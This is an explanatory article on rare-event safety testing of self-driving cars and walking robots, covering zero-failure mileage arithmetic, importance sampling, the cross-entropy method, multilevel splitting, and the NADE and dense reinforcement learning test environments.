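# Adversarial and critical-scenario sampling in the safety testing of autonomous vehicles and legged robots

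## Why are failures of self-driving cars and walking robots so hard to find and count?

Safety testing of autonomous vehicles and legged robots means running the machine on a road, in a laboratory or in a simulator to learn when it fails and how often. A machine near release seldom fails, so a tester who runs it under ordinary conditions may wait a very long time to see a failure. Running it many times and counting the failures often takes more runs than is practical. Many testers therefore create difficult situations on purpose, such as having another car swerve into a short gap or shoving the robot while it is walking. Researchers call this adversarial testing or critical-scenario sampling. A critical scenario is one that the tester judges likely to end in a failure or near-failure.

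### The parts of a test

The system under test is the vehicle, robot or controller whose safety is in question. The tester can partly control the environment around it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the word "disturbance" for whatever the tester changes in that environment to try to make the system fail. They define a failure as any violation of a safety requirement the tester specified.

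A scenario is one test run, defined by a starting state and the actions or disturbances the tester applies during it. In a cut-in, for example, a car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the system under test. The starting state is the two cars' speeds and the distance between them, the actions are the other driver's steering and braking over the next few seconds, and the failure is a collision. For a walking robot, the starting state is the position and speed of its joints, the disturbance might be a push to the torso, and the failure is a fall. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes both machines in this scheme, so the same mathematics covers both. The scheme also allows for chance, so the same starting state and the same push can lead to different outcomes.

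Even a short scenario can unfold in a huge number of ways. If another driver can choose among five accelerations every half second for ten seconds, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences from a single starting state.

Engineers can sometimes prove a small system safe by reasoning from its design, but Corso and colleagues note that large neural networks are generally too big for this. Testers then rely on black-box testing, in which they see only the system's inputs and behaviour. A regulator without access to a car's software has to do the same, however simple the design.

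How often a system fails depends on the scenarios it encounters. The nominal distribution, p, gives the frequency of each scenario in ordinary use. In driving, for example, gentle cut-ins with plenty of room are much more common than violent ones. Testers build p from recorded data or expert judgement, and any failure rate they report holds only for the p they used.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

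In Monte Carlo testing, the tester draws scenarios from the nominal distribution, runs them, and estimates the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. Often none of the runs fail, but that result still gives some information about the failure rate, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose the system fails with probability ε in each run and the runs are independent. It then survives n runs without a failure with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To claim with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is below ε, the tester needs this probability to be no larger than β. Taking logarithms gives

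n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is about −ε, and at 95% confidence ln β is ln 0.05, or about −3, so n is about 3/ε. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean runs, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many runs. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) says at least 1/ε runs are needed, but 1/ε clean runs give only about 63% confidence.

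The calculation is valid only if the system stays the same throughout testing and the scenarios come from p. For example, a thousand runs without a failure on an empty road do not support a claim about city traffic.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to road deaths, treating each mile as a run. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

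That claim takes the fewest miles to support because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Measuring a death rate requires observing deaths. The chance variation in a count of x rare events is about √x, so the 95% confidence interval extends by a fraction 1.96/√x of the estimate on either side. To reduce that fraction to 20%, the tester must observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the fleet is 20% better than human drivers takes even more miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's mileages for deaths and for more common events, all at 95% confidence.

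| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures on the way | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

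A determined company could drive enough test miles to assess how often its cars crash or injure people, but the fleets of 2016 could not drive enough to do the same for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release through test driving alone. They also thought their own figures were optimistic, partly because the human death rate used as a benchmark changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

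### What the largest fleet's mileage can show about deaths

Ten years later, one company has driven roughly the 275 million miles. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, announced on September 24 that its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It had earlier reported more than 220 million miles through March (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. Baidu's Apollo Go, in China, had announced more than 118 million driverless miles by February, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), but the Chinese government releases no crash data to compare with that mileage.

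If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, 271.3 million miles would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the rate for human drivers in 2013. But people have died in such crashes. Understanding AI recounts that in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the back of a Waymo that was pulling into a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another car and later died in hospital. NBC Bay Area had earlier reported a multi-car wreck in San Francisco as the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car.

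The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles counts every death, whoever was to blame. Leaving out crashes that the robotaxi did not cause would therefore require a human rate with the same exclusion. If those deaths are counted, each one raises the upper bound on the robotaxi's rate. One death raises the constant in 3/ε from 3 to about 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. With two deaths, 271.3 million miles would rule out only rates above 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate.

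The national benchmark is a poor match for Waymo's data because it averages over the whole country and every kind of road, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas. Crash rates differ so much from place to place that Waymo advises against using a national average at all. Waymo also says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category.

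The zero-failure formula also assumes one unchanging system, but Waymo's total combines miles from every software release the company has put on the road. More driving does not automatically fix this mismatch. A release that ran on the whole fleet for one quarter would gather about 50 million miles, and even with no deaths, that would rule out only rates above 6 deaths per 100 million miles. Pooling is reasonable if each release is at least as safe as the last, but that is an assumption about the engineering that mileage alone cannot confirm.

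The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of an expected 58. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of about 50 million of the driverless miles, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. These results make a low death rate plausible, but they don't measure it. Kalra and Paddock asked how to know that the cars are safe before they are deployed, and these results came after the cars had begun carrying passengers.

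### The curse of rarity

Simulation makes it easy to do many test runs, but the number needed to find a failure grows as the system becomes more reliable. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling, starting each run from a standing pose drawn from a fixed distribution. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. By the arithmetic above, a tester drawing poses at random would need about 330,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took. Across five such humanoids, the average wait for a first fall ranged from 60,000 to 180,000 runs. Simulated racing cars in the same study hit a wall after an average of 200 to 2,700 runs, so random testing was practical for some of them.

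Henry Liu and Shuo Feng named this difficulty the "curse of rarity". A driving scenario has many variables, and dangerous events are so improbable among their possible combinations that most of the data a tester collects contain almost no information about them. This also makes it hard to train a model to predict which situations are dangerous, because the model needs examples of failures, which the tester lacks. Uesato and colleagues estimated that learning a reasonable predictor from their humanoid's own falls would take significantly more than 300,000 runs.

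### Different aims, different kinds of efficiency

Because failures are rare, testers usually create dangerous scenarios on purpose. Advocates usually describe this as more efficient, but how efficient it is depends on the task. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, which differ greatly.

The simplest goal is falsification, which means finding at least one scenario in which the system breaks its safety requirement. Falsification ignores the nominal distribution, so a crash counts even if the cut-in that caused it would happen once in a billion miles. That is fine for an engineer looking for bugs, but it doesn't help an insurer, who needs to know how often crashes will happen. Falsification can also be too easy, because a hard enough shove will topple any walking robot.

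Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure scenario x with the highest probability p(x) under the nominal distribution. For the car, this might be an ordinary cut-in on a wet road. Engineers can use this scenario to decide what to fix first. Its probability does not give the total risk, because many less likely failures can together be more probable than the most likely one.

To get the total, the tester must estimate the failure rate, which is the probability that a scenario drawn from p ends in failure. This is the number regulators and insurers mostly need, and Corso and colleagues single it out as important for certification.

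Another aim of testing is to bound the worst case by showing that the system stays safe in every scenario within a stated set, or in all but a small fraction of them. Corso and colleagues leave proofs of safety against all disturbances to formal verification, which works from a mathematical model of the system. They warn that full coverage of a black-box system may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. Weng and colleagues nonetheless list a worst-case guarantee among the benefits that people commonly expect from adversarial testing.

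An excellent method for finding a failure can be worthless for estimating the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues state that if a tester already knew how likely the system was to fail from each starting state, running the worst state repeatedly would produce a failure in the fewest runs on average. For the humanoid, that means repeating one awkward pose until the robot falls. Those runs don't measure how often it falls from other poses. To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to spread the runs across more starting states and correct for having favoured the dangerous ones, which is the idea behind importance sampling.

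Efficiency is therefore measured differently for each goal. For falsification, the natural measure is the number of runs before the first failure. For estimating a failure rate, it is the number of runs needed to reach a chosen precision, such as an estimate within 20% of the truth. In a search for the likeliest failure, finding one quickly is of little use if a far likelier one remains undiscovered, and a black-box tester may be unable to tell whether one does. For a worst-case bound, the first failure refutes the claim of perfect safety, so the effort lies in the long stretch of testing in which nothing fails.

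Weng and colleagues point out that the stopping rules also differ. A falsification program stops after it finds a set number of failures, while a program that estimates risk runs until the observed failure rate settles within a tolerance. If the first takes a thousand runs and the second a million, the first is not a thousand times more efficient, because the two programs perform different tasks.

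## How does importance sampling estimate a failure rate from dangerous tests?

A tester who runs mostly dangerous scenarios sees far more failures than ordinary use would produce, so dividing failures by runs gives a rate that is much too high. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each failure. The tester draws scenarios from a proposal distribution, q, in which dangerous scenarios are common, and gives each failure an importance weight of p/q, where p is the nominal distribution. If the tester runs a scenario a thousand times more often than it occurs in ordinary use, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

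Suppose one in 10,000 cut-ins is violent in ordinary traffic, and the tester makes half of the test runs violent. A violent cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, the car crashes in 100 of the 500 violent cut-ins and in none of the gentle ones. The raw crash rate is 10%, but the weighted rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. A direct calculation gives the same rate, since one in 10,000 cut-ins is violent and the car crashes in a fifth of those.

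### The estimator and its proof

Let f(x) be the probability that a run of scenario x ends in failure. If the scenario settles everything that happens, f(x) is either 0 or 1. If chance also plays a part, it can lie in between. The failure rate is

ε = Σ p(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all scenarios and becomes an integral when they vary continuously. The tester draws n scenarios x₁, …, xₙ from q, runs each one, and records Cᵢ = 1 for a failure and Cᵢ = 0 otherwise. The estimate is

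ε̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Cᵢ, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals ε. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the short proof. A single run draws scenario x with probability q(x), fails with probability f(x), and then contributes w(x). Its expected contribution is therefore

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = ε.

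The q's cancel, and averaging n such runs leaves the expectation unchanged.

The cancellation works only for scenarios that the tester might draw, so q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x)f(x) is. In other words, q must cover every failure that can happen in ordinary use. If q leaves some out, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability under p, and more runs will not fix it. A tester doesn't know in advance where the failures are, so Owen's safe choice is to keep q above zero wherever p is.

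### The variance and the best proposal

An unbiased estimate is of little use if it changes wildly from one test to the next. Because C is either 0 or 1, C² equals C, and the variance of the estimate works out as

Var(ε̂) = (1/n) [Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − ε²].

Setting q = p gives Monte Carlo testing, with variance ε(1 − ε)/n. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true rate then takes about 100/ε runs. A good q gives high probability to the most likely failures, which makes the sum in the brackets small.

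When outcomes are deterministic, the best choice is p restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x) f(x)/ε.

Every run then fails and has weight ε, so the estimate has zero variance and a single run gives the right answer.

When outcomes are random, the best choice is different. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which

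(Σ p√f)² ≤ (Σ p²f/q)(Σ q) = Σ p²f/q.

The left side does not depend on q, so it is a lower bound on the sum in the variance. The sum equals this bound when q is proportional to p√f. The bound is usually greater than ε², so some variance remains even with the best choice of q.

For example, suppose a robot starts equally often from two poses, and falls in 1% of runs from one and 0.01% of runs from the other. The square roots of these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, so the tester should start ten times as many runs from the riskier pose, even though it leads to falls a hundred times as often. This takes about 60% as many runs as Monte Carlo for the same precision. The saving is small because the tester controls the starting pose but not the chance events during the run. If both poses were equally risky, choosing between them would save no runs.

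### Why the ideal is out of reach

Drawing directly from the ideal proposal for deterministic outcomes would require knowing which scenarios fail. Computing its weights would also require ε. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) point out in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that the constant that makes the ideal distribution add up to one is the probability the tester wants to estimate. With random outcomes, the tester would need to know f(x) for every scenario, and could then calculate ε without running a test.

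Testers therefore use an approximation. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network, f̂, to predict f(x) from records of their simulated humanoid's training, when it fell more often. They drew starting poses from p, kept each with probability √f̂(x), and ran the robot only from the poses they kept. Those poses follow a distribution proportional to p√f̂, which approximates the recommended p√f. Each has weight Z/√f̂(x), where Z is the average of √f̂ over poses drawn from p. Computing Z requires no runs, only many predictions, which take little compute.

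Errors in the network's predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as f̂ stays above zero wherever failures are possible. Doubling every prediction would not change the estimate, because Z would double too. The network therefore only has to learn which poses are riskier and by what factor. The method assumes that the finished robot fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If it falls from poses that never made the earlier versions fall, the network will predict its failures poorly.

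### A worked example

Let X be the strength of a sideways push on a walking robot, scaled so that X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the robot falls whenever X is greater than 4. The failure rate is then about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, and Monte Carlo testing needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%.

Now suppose the tester draws pushes from a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same standard deviation. About half of the runs end in a fall. The weight of a push of strength x is

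w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x),

which is about 0.00034 for a push of 4 and 0.000006 for a push of 5. The sum in the variance formula becomes the integral of w(x)p(x) over all x above 4. Completing the square turns this into e¹⁶ × P(X > 8), or about 5.53 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting ε², which is about 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, leaves a variance per run of about 4.5ε². The relative standard error is therefore √(4.5/n), and it reaches 10% after about 450 runs. The acceleration factor, meaning the number of runs the baseline method needs divided by the number the new method needs, is about 7,000.

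Pushing harder would produce even more falls but make the estimate worse. The table shows the effect of moving the centre of q.

| Centre of q | Share of runs that end in a fall | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 97.7% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

With q centred on 8, almost every run ends in a fall, but the estimate needs more than a million runs. In ordinary use, nearly all falls come from pushes just above 4. This proposal rarely produces such pushes, and each one has a very large weight compared with the rest. Centring q on 8 is therefore the best choice in the table for making the robot fall, but almost as bad as Monte Carlo for estimating how often it falls.

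A well-placed proposal saves more runs as failures become rarer. *Variance Reduction Methods II* (Haugh, 2004) uses a threshold of 20 instead of 4, so a Monte Carlo tester would need more than 10⁸⁸ draws, on average, to see one failure. With q centred on 20, the formula above gives about 2,400 runs for a 10% relative standard error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines an efficient method as one whose number of runs grows this slowly, at most as a power of log(1/ε), whereas the number of Monte Carlo runs grows in proportion to 1/ε.

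### Driving: a weight for every decision

The push is a single number, but a drive involves a long series of decisions by many other drivers. Suppose each of them chooses an action every second, such as braking or changing lanes. The probability of the whole drive is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probability of each later choice, given the traffic at that moment. If the tester leaves the starting state alone, the weight of the run is

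w = Π p(uₖ | sₖ)/q(uₖ | sₖ),

where sₖ is the state of the traffic at step k, uₖ stands for the other drivers' actions, and Π means that the terms are multiplied together. The car under test responds to a given situation in the same way under p and q, so its own behaviour cancels out. A black-box tester can therefore compute the weight without knowing how the car makes decisions.

Long products like this are very unstable. Suppose the tester changes the probabilities of every choice a little, so that the mean square of each ratio is 1.1 rather than 1, its value when q equals p. Ten vehicles that each make one choice per second for 20 seconds make 200 choices. If the choices are independent, the mean square of the whole weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and a few runs with enormous weights would dominate the estimate.

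*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, the variance is at least ε²(e^D − 1). Here ε is the failure rate and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the ideal proposal is from the tester's. If the tester's proposal is somewhat wrong about every choice, D grows in proportion to the number of choices, so the variance grows exponentially with that number.

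Feng and colleagues solve this by changing very few of the background vehicles' choices. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, and they cite US figures for 2018 that attribute about 91.5% of deaths to such crashes. In their traffic simulation, the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), nearly all background vehicles behave as they would in ordinary traffic, and only one at a time behaves dangerously.

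Feng and colleagues estimated ordinary driving behaviour from recordings of Michigan highways. Every second, each simulated driver chooses among 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. At each step, for every action available to every nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the probability that a driver would choose it in ordinary traffic by its "maneuver challenge", the estimated probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The product is the action's criticality, V.

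The program adds up V over each vehicle's possible actions to get a total, C, for that vehicle. If the largest total is above a threshold, which can be zero, the moment is critical and the vehicle with that total becomes the "principal other vehicle". Only that vehicle draws its action from a new distribution:

q(u | s) = α p(u | s) + (1 − α) V(u | s)/C(s).

The adversarial vehicle drives normally with probability α and otherwise chooses among the dangerous actions in proportion to their criticality. The other vehicles draw their actions from p, so their ratios are 1 and do not affect the weight.

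For example, suppose a driver ahead brakes hard once in 1,000 such moments, with a 20% chance of a crash, and cuts in sharply once in 10,000, with a 50% chance. No other action is dangerous. The criticalities are 0.0002 and 0.00005, and C is 0.00025. With α = 0.5, the driver brakes hard about 40% of the time and cuts in about 10% of the time. A run gets a factor of about 0.0025 for a moment when the driver brakes hard and a factor of 2 for a moment when the driver does something ordinary.

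No single factor can exceed 1/α, because q is always at least α times p. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed this safeguard, which mixes the nominal distribution into the proposal. Mixing in p also meets the condition for an unbiased estimate, because q is above zero wherever p is. Several factors of 2 multiplied together can still make a large weight, so it matters how often the program intervenes. Feng and colleagues tested two simulated self-driving cars, and the program changed 6.5 actions per mile for one and 5.4 for the other. In an average test run of 400 metres, nearby vehicles made about 90 choices, and the program altered one or two of them.

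The V/C part of the formula is close to the theoretical ideal. Corso and colleagues give the best step-by-step proposal distribution when each action fully determines the next state. It multiplies the ordinary probability of an action by the probability of failure from the state it leads to, then divides by the probability of failure from the current state. NADE uses the same calculation with estimated crash probabilities. Those estimates cannot come from the car under test, which is a black box, so Feng and colleagues used standard models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. If the car under test drives very differently from those models, the test takes more runs, but the estimate stays unbiased.

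Feng and colleagues also prove that the variance splits into two parts when the altered choices are independent of the rest. The first part depends on how well q matches the ideal for the altered choices, and the second on how much the unaltered choices affect the chance of a crash. NADE therefore works best when a single vehicle causes the danger. The second part could be large in a pile-up that depends on several drivers acting badly at once.

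The weights correct for the difference between q and simulated ordinary traffic, but not for any difference between that simulation and real roads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this second difference in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, which proposes NADE as part of an independent test for self-driving cars before large-scale deployment. Recorded driving contains very few dangerous events, so a simulator that copies it may get the crash rate wrong. They therefore let each simulated driver sometimes overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and adjust how often this happens until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics as closely as possible.

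### Learning the proposal in stages

In the robot example, the tester knew where to centre q. Usually a tester has to find out, and the cross-entropy method does this in stages. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising this divergence means maximising

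Σ p(x) f(x) ln q(x)/ε.

The unknown ε only rescales the sum, so the tester can find the best q without knowing ε. For many common families of distributions, including the normal, the solution is a weighted average of the failures.

But the tester needs some failures to average, and at first there are none. Kroese and colleagues solve this by starting with an easier target. The method needs a robustness score, a number such as the smallest gap between two cars that measures how close each run came to failure. It then works as follows:

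1. Draw perhaps 1,000 scenarios from the current q, starting with q = p, and run them.
2. Rank the runs by score and take the closest to failure, usually the worst 1% to 10%. The score at the edge of this group becomes a temporary definition of failure.
3. Refit q to the runs in the group, weighting each by p/q.
4. Repeat until the temporary definition reaches real failure, then refit q one last time using real failures.
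5. Draw a new and usually much larger sample from the final q, and compute the weighted failure rate.

In the robot example, the score is how far the push falls short of 4. With large samples, the strongest 10% of ordinary pushes are those above 1.28, and their average is 1.76, so the tester moves the centre of q there. In the second round, the threshold is 3.04 and the tester moves the centre to 3.3. In the third round, the strongest 10% all exceed 4, so the tester uses 4 as the threshold and moves the centre to 4.23. An estimate from this q needs about 450 runs, the same as when the centre is chosen by hand.

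The method can also show which variables matter. Kroese and colleagues applied it to a project with ten tasks of random length, averaging one day each, and estimated the probability that the project would take at least 20 days. After five rounds, the method raised the average length of nine tasks to between 2.2 and 4 days but left the tenth, which lay only on a short path through the project, at about 1.2 days. A final sample of a million draws gave a probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 2%, compared with 60% for Monte Carlo with the same number of draws.

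The cross-entropy method has two main weaknesses. If the chosen family of distributions contains nothing close to the ideal one, even its best member may be poor. The method also needs a score that distinguishes near-failures from safe runs. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether their humanoid fell, so they had no such score and learned from its earlier falls instead.

### Multilevel splitting

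Adaptive multilevel splitting also approaches failure in stages, but it does not use a family of distributions or importance weights. It breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. To reach failure, a run must first pass a series of less dangerous levels, so

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the tester draws N scenarios from p, ranks them by robustness score, and keeps, for example, the worst tenth. The score at the edge of that group defines the first level, which a scenario drawn from p has a probability of about 0.1 of reaching. The tester copies these scenarios until there are N again, then makes a series of small random changes to each copy, such as slightly harder braking, and rejects any change that would leave the scenario short of that level. The rule for accepting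 changes keeps the scenarios distributed as they would be under p, given that they have reached the level. The tester repeats the process from the ranking step until the next level would be failure itself.

In the robot example, the levels would be pushes of about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the pushes above the last level would exceed 4, so the estimate would be 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Each stage needs only a modest sample because it estimates a probability of at least 10%. However, each random change requires another run to see how the system responds.

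Corso and colleagues say that splitting works better than the cross-entropy method when a scenario has many variables. The accuracy of splitting depends on the random changes moving the copies far enough apart. If the copies stay close to a few ancestors, N of them contain much less information than N independent scenarios.

### Deciding when to stop

A tester using importance sampling doesn't know ε in advance, so the number of runs it will take is also unknown. The usual solution is to keep testing until the relative half-width is small enough. This is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate:

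relative half-width = z s/(ε̂ √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted results wᵢCᵢ, including the zeros from safe runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence or 1.645 for 90%. Until the first failure, the estimate is zero and the ratio has no value, so testing has to continue.

Feng and colleagues stopped testing at a relative half-width of 0.3. At 95% confidence, Monte Carlo testing reaches that threshold after about 43 failures. In the robot example, this takes about 1.35 million Monte Carlo runs, compared with about 190 runs with q centred on 4. The acceleration factor is still about 7,000, because changing the threshold scales both run counts equally. If one method stops at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, however, the looser threshold alone cuts the number of runs by a factor of nine.

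The rule measures only the variation among the runs so far, so a small half-width doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Arief and colleagues show that the estimate can be seriously low even when the half-width is small, if q has missed a whole region of failures.

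## How much faster has importance sampling been in practice?

Published acceleration factors for importance sampling range from about 14 to about 180,000. All are relative to plain Monte Carlo testing, but some are for finding a first failure and others are for estimating a failure rate. The systems tested also crash at very different rates, from once in a thousand runs for a simulated racing car to once in six million for a simulated driver.

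### From single lane changes to highway traffic

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, believed they were the first to create test scenarios for self-driving cars with importance sampling and the cross-entropy method. They fitted a statistical model to recorded lane changes by human drivers, then altered its probabilities to make risky lane changes common. They had tuned these alterations by hand in earlier work, but in this paper they used an iterative search to choose them. They then reweighted the results to estimate how the car would perform on real roads. O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to end-to-end driving software in 2018, and Norden and colleagues applied it to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in 2019.

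In 2021, Feng and colleagues argued that existing methods could handle only a few seconds of simple manoeuvres by very few vehicles. They proposed NADE, the simulated highway in which one nearby vehicle at a time sometimes drives dangerously. They compared it with Monte Carlo testing in the same traffic, using 400-metre runs, and stopped both methods when the relative half-width reached 0.3.

The tests used two simulated drivers. One followed standard formulas for keeping its distance and changing lanes. It crashed about once in 513,000 miles, close to the US average for human drivers on highways of one crash in 479,000 miles. The other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, and it crashed about once in 1.54 million miles.

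For the rule-based driver, Monte Carlo needed 43.9 million runs and NADE needed 87,400, a factor of about 500. For the learned driver, the counts were 141 million and 23,200, a factor of about 6,000. Part of the difference is that the learned driver crashed a third as often, so Monte Carlo needed about three times as many runs. But NADE also needed fewer runs for the learned driver, which is surprising because NADE estimates danger with a surrogate model of the car under test, and that surrogate used the same kind of formulas as the rule-based driver. A close match between the surrogate and the tested driver evidently does not guarantee a larger reduction in runs.

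The speedup also depends on whether the aim is to find crashes or to measure how often they happen. In the same experiment, the learned driver crashed in 4.6% of NADE runs, compared with about one in 6.2 million ordinary runs. NADE therefore produced crashes about 285,000 times as often, but it estimated the crash rate only 6,000 times faster, an almost fiftyfold difference between the two factors.

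### Dense reinforcement learning

In the 2021 version of NADE, the tester set a fixed probability that the chosen vehicle would draw from the dangerous actions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to adjust that probability from moment to moment, between 0.1% and 99.9%. The criticality calculation still picks the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre.

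The network's training reward comes directly from the variance of the crash-rate estimate. A run without a crash gets zero, while a run with a crash gets a penalty equal to its importance weight under the q being learned, multiplied by its weight under the distribution that generated the training runs. The average penalty equals the sum Σ p²f/q in the variance formula, so reducing the penalty also makes the estimate more precise.

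Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because crashes are rare. After each run, the algorithm adjusts the network for every decision, but in most moments nothing another driver did could have affected whether the car crashed. Those moments add random noise to the adjustment and, on average, no information.

Dense reinforcement learning deletes them from the training data. It works as follows:

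1. Mark a moment as critical if the other vehicles' choices at that moment could change the probability of a crash. In practice, the program uses the criticality calculation to identify these moments approximately.
2. Remove every other moment from the record of the run, and discard the run entirely if nothing remains.
3. Join the remaining moments in order, as if each led directly to the next.
4. Pass the reward or penalty back along this shortened chain.

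In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car under test to brake. This gave a vehicle behind the chance to change lanes 2.8 seconds later, and the two collided. The simulated drivers make ten decisions a second, so 28 uneventful steps separated the cut-in from the lane change. Dense learning connects the cut-in directly to the lane change.

Feng and colleagues prove that deleting the non-critical steps leaves the average adjustment to the network unchanged. If the noise at each step is unrelated to whether the step is critical, the variance of the adjustment also falls, to at most its original value multiplied by the share of steps that remain. They demonstrated this by training a network to cause as many crashes as possible with the eight nearest vehicles. The deletion removed 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the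 remaining steps, while an identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

The deletion applies only to training; test runs still play out in full, and the published speed-up factors count these complete runs. On 400 metres of two-lane highway, Monte Carlo needed 190 million runs to reach a relative half-width of 0.3, which is 2,100 times the average of 91,000 needed with the trained traffic. This baseline is unusually reliable because the team carried out 234 million Monte Carlo runs, and the two methods' crash rates agreed to within their precision. The factor ranged from 940 to 2,300 across seven highway settings, with two or three lanes and trips of 400 metres to 25 kilometres, and was 2,370 at a busy roundabout in Germany. Testing a second simulated driver in the same traffic, with no retraining, was also about a thousand times faster than Monte Carlo.

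NADE needed 87,400 runs for the rule-based driver in 2021, almost the same as the 91,000 in 2023. The speedup over Monte Carlo was four times larger in 2023 because crashes were rarer in that simulation, so Monte Carlo needed four times as many runs. The similar run counts do not show that the methods are equally efficient, because the simulators also differ in other ways. The clearest benefit of the neural network was that it allowed testing of whole commutes and roundabouts.

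### The track tests

The larger speedups, of about 10⁵, come from tests with a real car on empty tracks. The car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source automated driving system Autoware, drove on a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban course at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. A simulator filled both tracks with virtual vehicles. Roadside radio units sent the car's position to the simulator and the virtual vehicles' positions to the car, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. Autoware planned its route around the virtual vehicles as if they were real, but hitting one caused no damage.

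The crash-rate estimate reached a relative half-width of 0.3 after about 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues estimated that Monte Carlo testing would need 25 million and 21 million tests, or about 160,000 and 180,000 times as many. No car drove these Monte Carlo tests, which would have required 25 million laps, or 100 million kilometres, on the highway loop alone.

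The track tests also used simpler traffic than the main simulations. With the full model of human driving, the team expected to need around 10,000 laps instead of about 10 million, a thousandfold reduction. That was still too many for a university group, so they replaced the model with randomised versions of standard driving formulas, which cut the number to between 100 and 200. This further reduction came with a change in the nominal distribution, p, so it does not measure the speed-up for realistic traffic.

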